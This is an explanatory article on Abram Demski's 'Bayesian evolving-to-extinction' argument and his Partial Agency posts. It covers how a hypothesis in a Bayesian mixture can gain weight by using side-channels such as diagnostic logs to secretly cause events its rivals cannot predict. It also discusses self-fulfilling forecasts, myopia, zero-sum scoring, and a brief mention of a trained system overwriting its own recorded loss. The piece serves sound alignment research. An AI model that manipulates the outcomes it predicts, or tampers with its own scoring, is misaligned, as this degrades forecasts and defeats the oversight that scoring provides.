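# Bayesian evolving-to-extinction: how hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture can gain weight by harming prediction

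## What did Demski argue can go wrong in a Bayesian mixture?

Bayesian evolving-to-extinction is a way that a learning system made up of many competing predictors could go wrong. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in a 2020 post on the online forum LessWrong. Such a system compares its predictors and gives more weight to those that forecast best. Demski argued that if the predictors can also affect the events they forecast, one of them can gain weight by causing events that only it predicts, and the system then predicts worse than it would have without the interference. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where a gene can spread through a species while harming it.

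The comparison with biology has a mathematical basis, because Bayesian updating has the same form as a standard model of natural selection.

### How a mixture learns

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a program that outputs a probability for each thing that could happen next. Each hypothesis's weight in the average is the probability the mixture currently gives it, and the weights add up to one. If a mixture has two hypotheses, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and they put the chance of rain at 0.2 and 0.6, the mixture's forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

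Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

new weight = old weight × (the hypothesis's probability for what happened ÷ the mixture's probability for it)

If it rains, the first hypothesis's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.44 and the second's rises from 0.3 to 0.56. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. The odds between two hypotheses, meaning the ratio of their weights, are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome, because the mixture's own forecast cancels out.

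Forecasts in this setting are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.9 for something that then happens has a loss of 0.11 nats, and a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Taking logarithms of the update rule shows that, in each round, the logarithm of a hypothesis's weight rises by the mixture's loss minus the hypothesis's own loss. Demski's argument relies on this fact, which means that a hypothesis can gain weight either because its own loss is small or because the mixture's is large.

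Mixtures are attractive because their total loss is guaranteed to stay close to that of their best hypothesis. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out in an appendix, the excess is never more than the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting weight. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, it is at most 4.61 nats, however long the sequence runs. A mixture therefore needs only one good hypothesis to predict well, apart from this bounded excess loss.

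*Nacrith* (2026) describes a working text compressor that uses the same scheme. It blends the forecasts of a large language model with those of a much simpler model, which predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the few before it. The language model starts with a weight of 0.85. After every token, the program takes the logarithm of the probability each model gave that token, multiplies it by a learning rate, and adds the result to that model's log weight. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. With a learning rate of one, this is exactly Bayes' rule. The text to be compressed already exists, so no forecast can alter it. Demski asked what happens when forecasts can affect what they predict.

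### The same rule in natural selection

The replicator equation is a basic model of natural selection. A type's share of the next generation equals its present share times its fitness (its average number of descendants), divided by the population's mean fitness. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched these terms one by one with those of Bayes' rule. A hypothesis's weight before the update corresponds to a type's present share, and its weight after the update corresponds to the type's share of the next generation. The probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence corresponds to fitness, and the mixture's probability for the evidence to mean fitness. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the same correspondence independently. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths explain in *Evolution in Mind*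 that a hypothesis gains weight if the data were more probable under it than they were on average, just as a type spreads if its fitness is above average.

Both equations divide by the mean, which removes any information about how well the whole is doing. Biologists distinguish relative fitness, which is success compared with rivals, from absolute fitness, which is success on a fixed scale. Only relative fitness determines how the shares change. Demski illustrates the difference with an imaginary "toxic gas gene", which makes the air harder to breathe for every member of a species but slightly less so for its carriers. To use invented numbers, suppose that each animal has a single parent and leaves 1.1 surviving offspring on average in clean air. In the gas, carriers leave 0.9 and the others 0.8. The carriers' share then grows while the population shrinks by at least a tenth every generation.

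Demski took the idea from "Evolving to Extinction", a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written widely on AI and human reasoning. Yudkowsky argued against the belief that evolution works for the good of the species, and gave a real example. Some mice carry a variant of the male sex chromosome that makes them father only sons, all of whom inherit it. The variant leaves twice as many copies of itself as the ordinary chromosome. Females become scarcer as it spreads, but this doesn't help the ordinary chromosome catch up, because carriers are still as likely to mate as other males. If the variant took over completely, no females would be left. Yudkowsky mentions speculation that competition between separate groups of mice has kept it rare. Demski acknowledges that the competition in this case is between genes, but he found the comparison between individuals more useful for his purpose.

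Demski argues that a mixture's forecasts can become less accurate. He calls his title a hyperbole because nothing in his model corresponds to extinction. The weights of a mixture always add up to one, so there is always a full "population" of hypotheses.

In ordinary uses of Bayes' rule, the gap between relative and absolute success hardly matters. The hypotheses don't influence events, so moving weight towards the better forecasters tends to improve the mixture's forecasts. Shalizi proved that, under certain conditions, the weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that generates the data, even if every hypothesis is wrong. The proof assumes that the hypotheses cannot alter that process. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as "an extra simple case of the replicator equation", because a hypothesis's fitness does not depend on how much weight it or its rivals have. Harper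 notes the same restriction. In biology, fitness often does depend on the rest of the population, and selection then need not raise mean fitness. Suchow and colleagues limit the claim that selection increases mean fitness to organisms with one copy of each gene, variation at a single site and no mutation.

### The diagnostic logs

In Demski's thought experiment, a Bayesian predictor has a large but fixed number of hypotheses. Their official output is predictions, but any of them can also write to diagnostic logs that humans read. These logs are a side-channel, a way for a hypothesis to affect the world other than through its official prediction. For instance, a hypothesis could print stock tips in the logs, and some readers might trade on them. Demski adds that readers are likely to pay more attention to the logs of more probable hypotheses. A hypothesis's prospects then depend on the distribution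 of weight, and the setting is no longer Shalizi's extra simple case.

Using the logs to make events easier to predict would reduce a hypothesis's loss, but it would not increase its weight if the other hypotheses found those events just as easy to predict. Suppose a hypothesis wrote a message in the log that led people to keep to a strict routine, and every hypothesis then forecast the routine with probability 0.99. The whole system's forecasts would improve, but no weight would move, because each hypothesis would give the outcome the same probability as the mixture did.

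A message has the opposite effect if it leads people to do something that only the hypothesis that produced it predicts. The other hypotheses give the event a low probability, so the update transfers weight from them to that hypothesis. Demski concludes that the hypotheses that would eventually dominate the system are those that make events as unpredictable as possible for it, while some hypothesis within it can still predict them. He compares this to prediction markets, which can give people an incentive to bring about rare events they have bet on.

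The post contains no figures, so the following example illustrates the argument but is not Demski's. Suppose a mixture has 100 hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.01, and a rare event has a probability of 0.01 in every round. One hypothesis, the manipulator, writes a message in the log that leads readers to raise the event's probability to 0.9, and it forecasts 0.9. The other 99 keep forecasting 0.01. The readers act on the message from the start, even though the manipulator has little weight.

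The mixture's first forecast for the event is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0189. If the event happens, the mixture's loss is 3.97 nats. The manipulator gave the event 90 times the probability that its rivals did, so its odds against them rise by a factor of 90, from 1:99 to roughly 1:1. A second occurrence multiplies the odds by 90 again.

| | At the start | After one occurrence | After two occurrences |
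|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator's weight | 0.01 | 0.476 | 0.988 |
| Weight of each rival | 0.01 | 0.0053 | 0.0001 |
| Mixture's forecast for the next round | 0.019 | 0.434 | 0.889 |
| Mixture's loss if the event happens again (nats) | 3.97 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

On average, the event fails to occur in one round out of ten. The manipulator's odds then drop to about a tenth of what they were, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.1 and the others gave it 0.99. The average change in its log-odds is therefore 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29, a gain of 3.82 nats a round.

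That figure also follows from a general result. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (Lloyd, 2025) uses the parallel with evolution to study organisms that reproduce in proportion to the energy they can use, and derives the average growth of a hypothesis's log weight. This growth equals the mixture's relative entropy minus the hypothesis's own, where relative entropy is the extra average log loss a forecaster has because its probabilities differ from the true ones. When we subtract the rival's growth from the manipulator's, the mixture's term cancels, leaving the rival's relative entropy minus the manipulator's. The manipulator's forecast of 0.9 is exactly right, so its relative entropy is zero. The rival forecasts 0.01 when the true probability is 0.9, so its relative entropy, and therefore the difference in growth, is 3.82 nats.

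The formula also shows why the manipulator gains most by causing rare events. If it had used its message to prevent the event, and had forecast that the event would not happen, it would have gained only 0.01 nats a round on its rivals, because their forecast of 0.01 would already have been almost right. The strategy also depends on the message having its effect. If the manipulator tried to cause the event but readers ignored the message and the probability stayed at 0.01, it would lose about 2.2 nats a round to its rivals.

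The manipulation makes the mixture's predictions worse. Without it, all 100 hypotheses would have correctly forecast a probability of 0.01, with an average loss of 0.056 nats a round. In the first round with the manipulator active, the average loss is 3.57 nats. The guarantee about total loss still holds. After two occurrences the mixture has lost 4.80 nats and the manipulator 0.21, and the difference of 4.59 is just within the permitted 4.61. But the guarantee only compares the mixture with its best hypothesis on the events that happened. It does not limit how much harder those events were to predict than the ones that would have happened without the manipulator.

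### Can a hypothesis want anything?

Demski writes that a hypothesis "wants" to score well against the others. A reader of the post objected that in probability theory a hypothesis is an event, which is static and so cannot change its predictions to get a better score or print a manipulative message. The reader asked what other formalism Demski had in mind.

Another reader, Vaniver, answered that the post made sense as a description of an ensemble of models that each output both probabilities and arbitrary text, with weights that depend on past performance. Saying that the models want weight is then shorthand for talking as though they were aiming at whatever behaviour the system rewards, without supposing that any of them has a preference. Demski agreed that the pure theory leaves implementation aside, but pointed out that in an actual system with a rich set of hypotheses, each hypothesis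 could be a piece of code that does a variety of things. By "want" he meant that hypotheses which act in certain ways tend to gain weight, so anyone who inspects the influential hypotheses is more likely to find those strategies. He was uneasy about his vocabulary, and a footnote to the post concedes that it is unclear in what sense Bayesian updating optimises for anything.

These replies answer the objection but narrow the claim. The argument applies to mixtures of programs that have effects, and it does not challenge Bayes' theorem itself. The programs can still be very simple. The manipulator in the example could consist of one fixed sentence for the log and one fixed number, 0.9, with no planning and no model of its readers. It must be in the set from the beginning, however, because updating corresponds to selection without variation, as Shalizi notes, and cannot produce new hypotheses.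 This is one of the differences from evolution, which Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) discuss alongside the equivalences in *Bayes and Darwin*. A larger and more varied set of programs is more likely to include one that happens to pair a message with the right forecast.

A third reader blamed the engineering, saying that a system like this contains "players" rather than hypotheses and that a better design would avoid the problem. Demski questioned whether a good design would have to do without diagnostic logs. He pointed out that even a brain has side-channels, since electrodes on the scalp can pick up its activity. He also thought the argument would work without the logs. If people use the predictions themselves to make decisions, the hypotheses can affect one another's scores through the consequences, though he admitted that this version illustrates the problem less clearly.

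## When does competition between predictors reward surprises?

A forecaster's average log loss on an event has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the event + relative entropy of the forecast

Entropy is the average loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so it depends only on the event. Relative entropy is the additional average loss caused by a forecaster's own errors. In the 100-hypothesis example, the event that the manipulator promotes has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Each rival's relative entropy is 3.82 nats, which brings its average loss to 4.15 nats a round.

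A predictor without competitors can improve its score by reducing either part of its loss. Once its forecasts are accurate, only the entropy is left, and the predictor can lower that only by making the event more predictable. Competition removes this incentive. Two predictors that forecast the same event have the same entropy term, so subtracting one loss from the other leaves only the difference between their relative entropies. A predictor whose forecast is already right can therefore increase its lead only if its rivals' forecasts get worse.

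Demski concludes that the winners make events as unpredictable as possible. This is right if "unpredictable" means unexpected by the other hypotheses, but randomness in itself doesn't give a hypothesis more weight. The table's figures are for rivals that keep forecasting 0.01 and a manipulator that always forecasts the true probability.

| Probability of the event after the message | Entropy (nats) | Manipulator's average gain on each rival (nats a round) |
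|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 (no effect) | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.61 |

The manipulator gains less than half as much from an even chance as from a certainty, although an even chance has the highest entropy. Relative entropy is a convex function of the true probability (its graph curves upwards), so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. The manipulator therefore gains most by always bringing about the event that its rivals think least likely.

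### How much harm can a manipulator do?

The guarantee on a mixture's total loss limits the damage. The probability that a mixture gives to a whole sequence of events is the average of its hypotheses' probabilities for that sequence, weighted by their starting weights. This average is at least the manipulator's starting weight times the manipulator's probability for the sequence. Taking logarithms gives the limit of 4.61 nats on the mixture's excess loss. Because the proof does not depend on what caused the events, the limit also holds for events that a hypothesis caused.

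If the manipulator makes the event certain and forecasts it with certainty, its loss is zero, and the mixture can never lose more than 4.61 nats in total. Without interference, the mixture's small losses in each round would exceed that total after 83 rounds. From then on, the mixture's total log loss is lower with the manipulator than without it.

Lasting harm therefore requires something more, such as a world that stays less predictable or a succession of new manipulators. If the manipulator can raise the event's probability only to 0.9, even a perfect forecaster loses 0.325 nats in every round instead of 0.056. If a second hypothesis starts to cause events that the first does not predict, the first one's loss rises too, and staying close to it no longer protects the mixture. The second takeover can also add more loss than the first. After two occurrences in the example, each rival's weight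 is down to about 0.00012, and a takeover from that weight can add up to 9 nats to the mixture's loss. Log loss also doesn't depend on what the events are. If a manipulator caused a stock market crash every day, the mixture would soon predict the crashes with almost no loss, but they would continue.

The guarantee misses the first kind of harm because it compares losses on the sequence that occurred. Research on online learning, in which an algorithm learns from one round to the next, has the same problem. Researchers usually measure an algorithm by its regret, which is its loss minus that of the best fixed alternative in the same circumstances. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the algorithm. In one of their examples, a particular opening move leads to the maximum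 loss in every later round, whatever the player does next, while any other opening leads to no loss. A player who opens with the bad move has zero regret, because no change of move in a later round would have helped. They also point out that an algorithm can achieve low regret by provoking the environment into punishing every action equally, which makes the alternatives look as bad as the algorithm's own choices.

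They instead propose policy regret, which compares the player's loss with the loss it would have had by following the alternative from the start. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies this measure to opponents that adapt to a learner's recent behaviour. In the example, over 1,000 rounds with the event's probability at 0.9, the mixture's ordinary regret is at most 4.61 nats. Its policy regret against one of the honest hypotheses is about 270 nats, provided that using the honest hypothesis alone would have kept the manipulator's log hidden.

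Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive environment. But if the environment responds only to the last few moves, an algorithm can do so by repeating each action for a batch of rounds and judging it by its average loss over the batch. For a mixture, this would mean using one hypothesis at a time and showing readers only that hypothesis's log. The hypothesis would then be scored on its full loss in the world it helped to create, including the part due to entropy. This would work if readers soon forgot the log, but not if a single message could do lasting damage, such as ruining a bank. The proofs also assume losses between 0 and 1, and log loss can exceed 1.

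### What if readers pay little attention at first?

The example gave the manipulator its full influence at once. If attention is instead proportional to weight, in line with Demski's suggestion about readers, a manipulator with a weight of 0.01 has a hundredth of its full effect and raises the event's probability only from 0.01 to 0.0189. If it forecasts this probability correctly, it gains about 0.003 nats a round on its rivals, instead of 3.82.

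The manipulator's influence grows with its weight, so the process speeds up. But if its log-odds rose at the average rate in each round, it would still need nearly 200 rounds to reach half of the total weight. A manipulator that always forecast 0.9 would lose more than 2 nats a round at the start, so a successful one must adjust its forecast to its current influence. Its rivals must also fail to adjust their forecasts throughout this time, even though the event has become more common. A rival that based its forecasts on how often the event had happened would catch up with the change, which would shrink the manipulator's gain. Rapid takeover therefore depends on readers who respond strongly to a hypothesis with little weight in the mixture.

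### Influence through the forecast itself

When people respond to the official forecasts instead of the logs, the forecasts change the probability of the outcomes they predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. It tends to favor events that are easy to predict over surprising ones.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, illustrated this with a model that has two possible outcomes, A and B. In each round, the system draws one at random according to its current beliefs and announces it. If it announces A, A happens with probability 99% and B with probability 1%. If it announces B, B always happens. The system is a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses all assume that A has some fixed frequency, unaffected by the announcements.

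Suppose the learner announces B half the time. B then happens in 50.5% of rounds, because one in a hundred announcements of A is followed by B. The learner takes this as evidence that B is slightly more common than it had assumed and announces B more often, which makes B more common still. Kosoy showed that the learner ends up always announcing B, a state with zero entropy, as long as its initial beliefs do not rule out any range of frequencies. This happens because announcing B is more reliably self-fulfilling than announcing A.

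In this model, the world responds only to what the whole system announces, not to individual hypotheses. The system seldom announces an outcome to which it assigns low probability. A hypothesis with little weight can therefore rarely use the announcements to cause outcomes to which the other hypotheses assign low probability.

A lone forecaster that deliberately maximises its score also favours predictable events, and may give false forecasts as well. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The 60% forecast has the worst expected log loss of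 the three because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. But the formula they give for the readers' reaction implies that the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, which is not a fixed point because it would raise the true probability only to about 94%. The forecaster would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to cause the run.

Competition weakens this incentive too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader in a prediction market has little weight, the market's forecast settles close to a fixed point. A small trader can hardly move the price, so it has little reason to choose a bet for its effect on the public.

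### Prediction markets and rare events

Traders can also affect events outside the market, which again gives them an incentive to cause surprises. Demski had discussed this before his post on Bayesian mixtures, in connection with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 1 cent when the market puts the event's probability at 1%. Anyone who buys the contract and then causes the event makes a profit of 99 times their stake. Someone who plans to prevent the event pays 99 cents for the opposite contract and makes a profit of only 1 cent. Demski called this the entropy-market problem, and worried that it is easier to cause unexpected destruction than unexpected good.

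Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic. A hypothesis's weight changes as if all of it had been bet at the odds implied by the mixture's forecast, which is why the manipulator's weight grows almost 48-fold when the event first happens.

Demski's first remedy was to make traders lock up a reserve that they always get back. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader can raise the event's probability to 0.2. The contract is then worth 20 cents on average, a return of 100%. With a reserve of 50 cents, the trader has to put up 60 cents and gets back 70 on average, so the return falls to about 17%. But because the reserve carries no risk, an outside lender would supply it for a small fee, which would restore most of the original return.

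His second remedy combines reserves for bets on unlikely events with loans for bets on likely ones, so that forcing an outcome always yields a return of 100%. For the contract at 10 cents, the reserve is 80 cents, so the trader pays 90 cents and receives $1.80 if the event happens and 80 cents if it does not. The other side borrows those 80 cents and puts up only 10 cents of its own. Because the reserve funds a loan that the borrower might fail to repay, outside lenders have more reason to hesitate. But people who bet on unlikely events get worse terms than in an ordinary market, and might prefer to trade elsewhere.

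Both schemes reduce the reward for foreseeing an unlikely event along with the reward for causing it. Demski also acknowledged that neither stops people from profiting from events they can control, and that he had ignored how hard different events are to cause or prevent.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identified all the proper scoring rules (rules under which honest forecasts score best) that never reward a forecaster for acting against the interests of whoever runs the scheme. Their examples of the problem are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully, which might encourage sabotage. With *n* forecasters, any scheme that prevents such incentives can cost, in the worst case, on the order of *n* times as much as one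 that does not.

This setting is close to Demski's diagnostic logs, because the forecasters act on the world separately from their forecasts. A Bayesian mixture cannot use the solution without changes, because its total weight is fixed, which leaves no extra reward to hand out, and Bayes' rule does not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones.

### Zero-sum scoring

Hudson (2025) concludes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that competition between predictors can remove their incentive to influence events, which seems to contradict Demski's conclusion. In the paper, a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of several actions and then chooses one. A lone predictor can gain by steering this choice. Suppose a good outcome has a probability of 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. If the predictor reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the predictor's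 average log loss is 0.69 nats. If it falsely reports 0.2 for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, and the predictor's average loss is only 0.56 nats. Nobody discovers the false report, because the decision-maker never takes the first action.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker judges each action only by its most favourable forecast. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest.

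In the example, an honest second predictor would report 0.5 for the first action, and the decision-maker would take it. The predictor that reported 0.2 would then score 0.22 nats worse than its rival on average. Even if it had steered the decision to the second action, it would have gained nothing, because both predictors would have forecast the outcome equally well. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee the result.

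Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. To make manipulation easy to learn, the training method let the predictor learn from its effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a predictor had already learned. The most effective version set two slightly different copies of the predictor against each other, which reduced manipulation faster and more fully than removing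 the original incentive did.

Hudson's theorem and Demski's argument both rely on entropy cancelling between rivals, but they differ in what the rivals know. The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. Any honest forecast then has zero relative entropy whatever the decision-maker does, so no choice of action gives one predictor an advantage over another. Demski's manipulator gains an advantage because its rivals do not know what its message will make people do.

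When one predictor knows more than another, zero-sum scoring no longer removes the incentive to steer. Suppose the second predictor in the example knows nothing and forecasts 0.5 for both actions. On average, the informed predictor scores the same as its rival if the decision-maker takes the first action, but 0.13 nats higher if the decision-maker takes the second. A side-channel makes unequal knowledge likely, because a predictor that can send a secret message knows something about the future that its rivals do not. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work, but notes that the slightly different copies in the experiments did not become dishonest. But those copies came from the same network, and neither had a secret way to affect the outcome.

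## In what sense is Bayes' rule short-sighted?

A forecaster can reduce its loss by changing its forecasts to fit the world or by making the world match them. Log loss does not distinguish between the two. But when we say that a system learns, we mean that it changes its beliefs, and ordinary training seems to produce systems that do this without also trying to change the world. Demski asked why in *Partial Agency*, a sequence of six posts from 2019 and 2020 that ends with the one on Bayesian mixtures. In the sequence, a system has partial agency if it optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others, and full agency if it uses them all.

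### Three descriptions

The opening post, also called *Partial Agency*, describes the pattern in three ways. Demski took the term "stop-gradients" from a colleague, Scott Garrabrant. In the training of neural networks, a gradient shows how to change each of the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Programmers can block the gradient along a chosen path, and training then ignores any effect that travels along it. Demski finds the same structure in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best response to the others' strategies. If f(s, t) is the payoff from playing strategy s when the other players expect t, an equilibrium strategy s* satisfies

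s* = the strategy s that maximises f(s, s*)

A player's strategy affects the payoff through the player's own actions and through what the other players expect. The equation maximises over the actions while holding the expectations fixed.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used the term "myopia", which describes the pattern in terms of time. Players who train on a repeated game but learn only from the current round's payoff ignore how their play affects later rounds. Demski's example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. To use invented payoffs, suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −10 for a crash. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each goes straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1 a round. A driver with a reputation for always going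 straight would get 1 a round, because the other driver would do best to swerve. But building that reputation may take a few crashes, and training on one round at a time does not count the later benefit.

Demski used the word "directionality" to describe how we fit beliefs to reality and not the reverse. He also saw directionality in preferences, since we try to change the world to suit them rather than adjusting them to the world.

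### Why manipulation doesn't pay if others can share the gain

Partial agency is puzzling because selection usually drives a system towards the maximum of some function, and a competitor that also used the ignored channels should be able to do better. Demski called this the partial agency paradox and answered it with the example of a learner that faces two questions in turn.

Suppose the learner can answer the first question in a way that makes the second easier but slightly worsens its score on the first. The post gives no figures, so suppose that both questions are coin tosses and an honest forecaster loses 0.69 nats on each. A manipulative hypothesis loses an extra 0.1 nats on the first question, and its answer fixes the outcome of the second in a way that every hypothesis can predict. Its total loss falls from 1.39 nats to 0.79. But a rival that answers the first question honestly and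 then predicts the fixed outcome of the second loses only 0.69. Both lose less than they would without the manipulation, yet the manipulator's log-odds against its rival fall by 0.1 nats with every pair of questions, so its odds halve after about seven pairs.

Demski calls such rivals parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without giving anything up to produce it. He first made the argument about patterns inside a neural network, where training strengthens whatever gave a good answer to the second question but doesn't specifically strengthen whatever made that question easy. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, by contrast explicitly gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

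Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the effect arises because many learning algorithms assume their examples are independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses, does not assume this and still does not systematically learn to manipulate its data. Bayes' rule takes no account of how much weight a hypothesis had when the mixture made its prediction. The parasite therefore keeps gaining until the manipulator has too little weight to shift the mixture's answers, and the second question becomes hard again.

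He tentatively explained the paradox by suggesting that selection processes produce partial agency by default. To learn, a system has to try roughly the same thing many times and get feedback. Learning this way tends to divide the system's experience into episodes and ignore how one episode affects another. He stressed that he was not claiming this about every learning algorithm.

A later post in the sequence, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, adds a reason why prediction in particular works this way. The outcome shows what the prediction should have been, and so which way to adjust the predictor. A reward doesn't show which of a system's actions earned it, or what other actions would have earned. Demski suggested that a system learning to act must therefore learn to predict first, and that relying on a predictive model may always bring some myopia. He labelled the post "slightly crazy" and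 did not give this idea a high probability.

Demski revised the post after readers pointed out policy-gradient methods, which learn to act by crediting each reward to all the actions that came before it. These methods need no predictive model, but their estimates are much noisier, and as far as he could tell, the methods work only if the system keeps returning to similar situations.

### An objection from evolutionary algorithms

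The commenter Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms, which copy the most successful models in a population with small random changes, would not be myopic. In Ofer's example, no model can beat chance in the first round, but models with a high value of one parameter give answers that make the second round more predictable. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, would not raise this parameter, because raising it does not directly improve the answers in either round. But Ofer expected an evolutionary algorithm to raise it, since models with the high value would do better in the second round.

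Demski asked why models with the high value would do better than the rest of the population. If the second round becomes easier for every model, those without the high value benefit just as much. Ofer agreed, called the example "utterly confused and incorrect", and withdrew the reasoning behind it.

Demski's reply depends on the models facing the same second round. If each model had its own copy of the environment, those with the high value would keep the whole benefit and spread. In the same discussion, Demski accepted that full agency could result if the environment can be simulated and restarted, because the algorithm can then judge each model's behaviour as a whole from outside.

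### Surprises cannot be shared

*Partial Agency* already notes that the argument fails if the pattern that manipulates the second question also happens to be the one that exploits the result. Demski considered this case fragile, because any other pattern that could give the easy answer would take part of the gain.

Secrecy removes this weakness, because parasites can benefit from a manipulation only if they can predict its results. Suppose the manipulator again gives up 0.1 nats on the first question, but only it can foresee how the second will turn out. Its rival still forecasts 0.5 on the second and loses 0.69 nats, so the manipulator gains about 0.6 nats on its rival with each pair of questions. The diagnostic logs in Demski's thought experiment make this kind of secrecy possible.

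This also limits what the two-question example shows. The secretive manipulator takes a loss on one question to gain on a later one, and Bayes' rule rewards it. So competition discourages manipulation across questions only when other hypotheses can predict the effect.

Demski had sketched part of this reasoning in October 2019, in notes on his short story about a prediction machine. If a system rewards its parts for improving its forecasts but does not penalise them for making events harder to forecast, a part can gain by disturbing events and then correcting the forecasts. He wrote at the time that he did not particularly trust the argument.

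### A formal definition and its gap

In another post that month, Demski tried to define myopia for a system that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. He wrote fₙ(i) for the weight given to reward i in decision n. If the weights are the same for every decision, they can be written as a single function f(i), and the decisions all serve one goal. An objective is myopic if no single f(i) fits every decision.

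In the strictest case, which he called absolute myopia, each decision is evaluated only by its own reward, so fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. In the two-question example, the first decision is then to reject the trade, because the loss of 0.1 nats counts and the gain of 0.69 does not. If both rewards had equal weight in both decisions, the first decision would be to accept.

A system can be impatient without being myopic by this definition. Suppose each decision weights a reward k steps ahead by 0.5ᵏ, so that fₙ(i) = 0.5ⁱ⁻ⁿ. Multiplying all of decision n's weights by the same positive number does not change its preferences, so we can multiply them by 0.5ⁿ to get 0.5ⁱ, which does not depend on n. The system gives little weight to the distant future, but all its decisions give rewards the same relative weights.

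The definition rules out giving a bad forecast now to make a later one easier, but not manipulation within a single prediction. An absolutely myopic predictor can still choose the self-fulfilling forecast that leaves the least uncertainty, because this improves its reward for that decision. Wei Dai, a commenter on the opening post, had already pointed out a more drastic possibility, that a trained system could take over the computer and overwrite its recorded loss on the current question. Demski agreed that his three descriptions were therefore not equivalent and that myopia might be the weaker condition.

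He also considered a broader definition, under which a system is myopic if it refuses some Pareto improvements, which are changes that increase some rewards and reduce none. This definition covers manipulation within a single prediction, but he found it unsatisfying because it describes only what a myopic system fails to do.

Demski presented the 2020 post on Bayesian mixtures as an example of partial agency within a single prediction. That post and the earlier ones distinguish three things that a learning process might favour.

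| What the process favours | Manipulation that it can reward |
|---|---|
| Low total loss over all questions | Accepting a loss on one question to make later ones easier |
| Low loss on each question by itself | Choosing a self-fulfilling forecast that leaves little uncertainty |
| A lower loss than rival hypotheses on each question | Causing an event that the rivals consider unlikely |

Bayes' rule belongs in the bottom row. Demski describes it as optimising myopically for each hypothesis, without regard to the mixture's overall accuracy.

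But Demski did not think this was the myopia one would want from a purely predictive system. If myopia means non-strategic behaviour, he wrote, "this isn't myopia at all", because the system ends up manipulating events. He preferred to call it partial agency. He was somewhat encouraged that optimisation could break down into units smaller than a single prediction, since this left room for a "true myopia" that would rule out manipulation there too.

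### An objective that ignores consequences

Hubinger proposed a stricter standard in a comment on Demski's definition. He distinguished objectives about the state of the world from those about the system's own experience and those about its output. An objective about the world could easily lead to full agency. One about the system's experience might lead it to gather resources and run simulations of itself having the experiences it valued. Hubinger wanted an objective that depends only on the output and ignores what the output causes. He accepted that self-fulfilling forecasts would still be possible, but was not very concerned about them unless something was choosing among them with hostile intent.

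Demski worried that the distinction would not hold. Given any goal about the world, we can calculate how well each output would serve it and call the result a goal about outputs, without changing how the system behaves. He supposed that Hubinger meant to allow only sufficiently simple goals. Hubinger agreed with the worry but thought simplicity was the wrong test, and suggested "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output". This excludes Demski's converted goal because it is calculated from the outputs' consequences, even if the values it assigns to outputs look like those of an acceptable goal.

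Bayes' rule does not meet this standard when hypotheses can affect events. It scores each hypothesis on what happened, including anything the hypothesis caused. To meet the standard, the system would have to score forecasts against outcomes that the hypotheses could not have influenced, such as records of past events.

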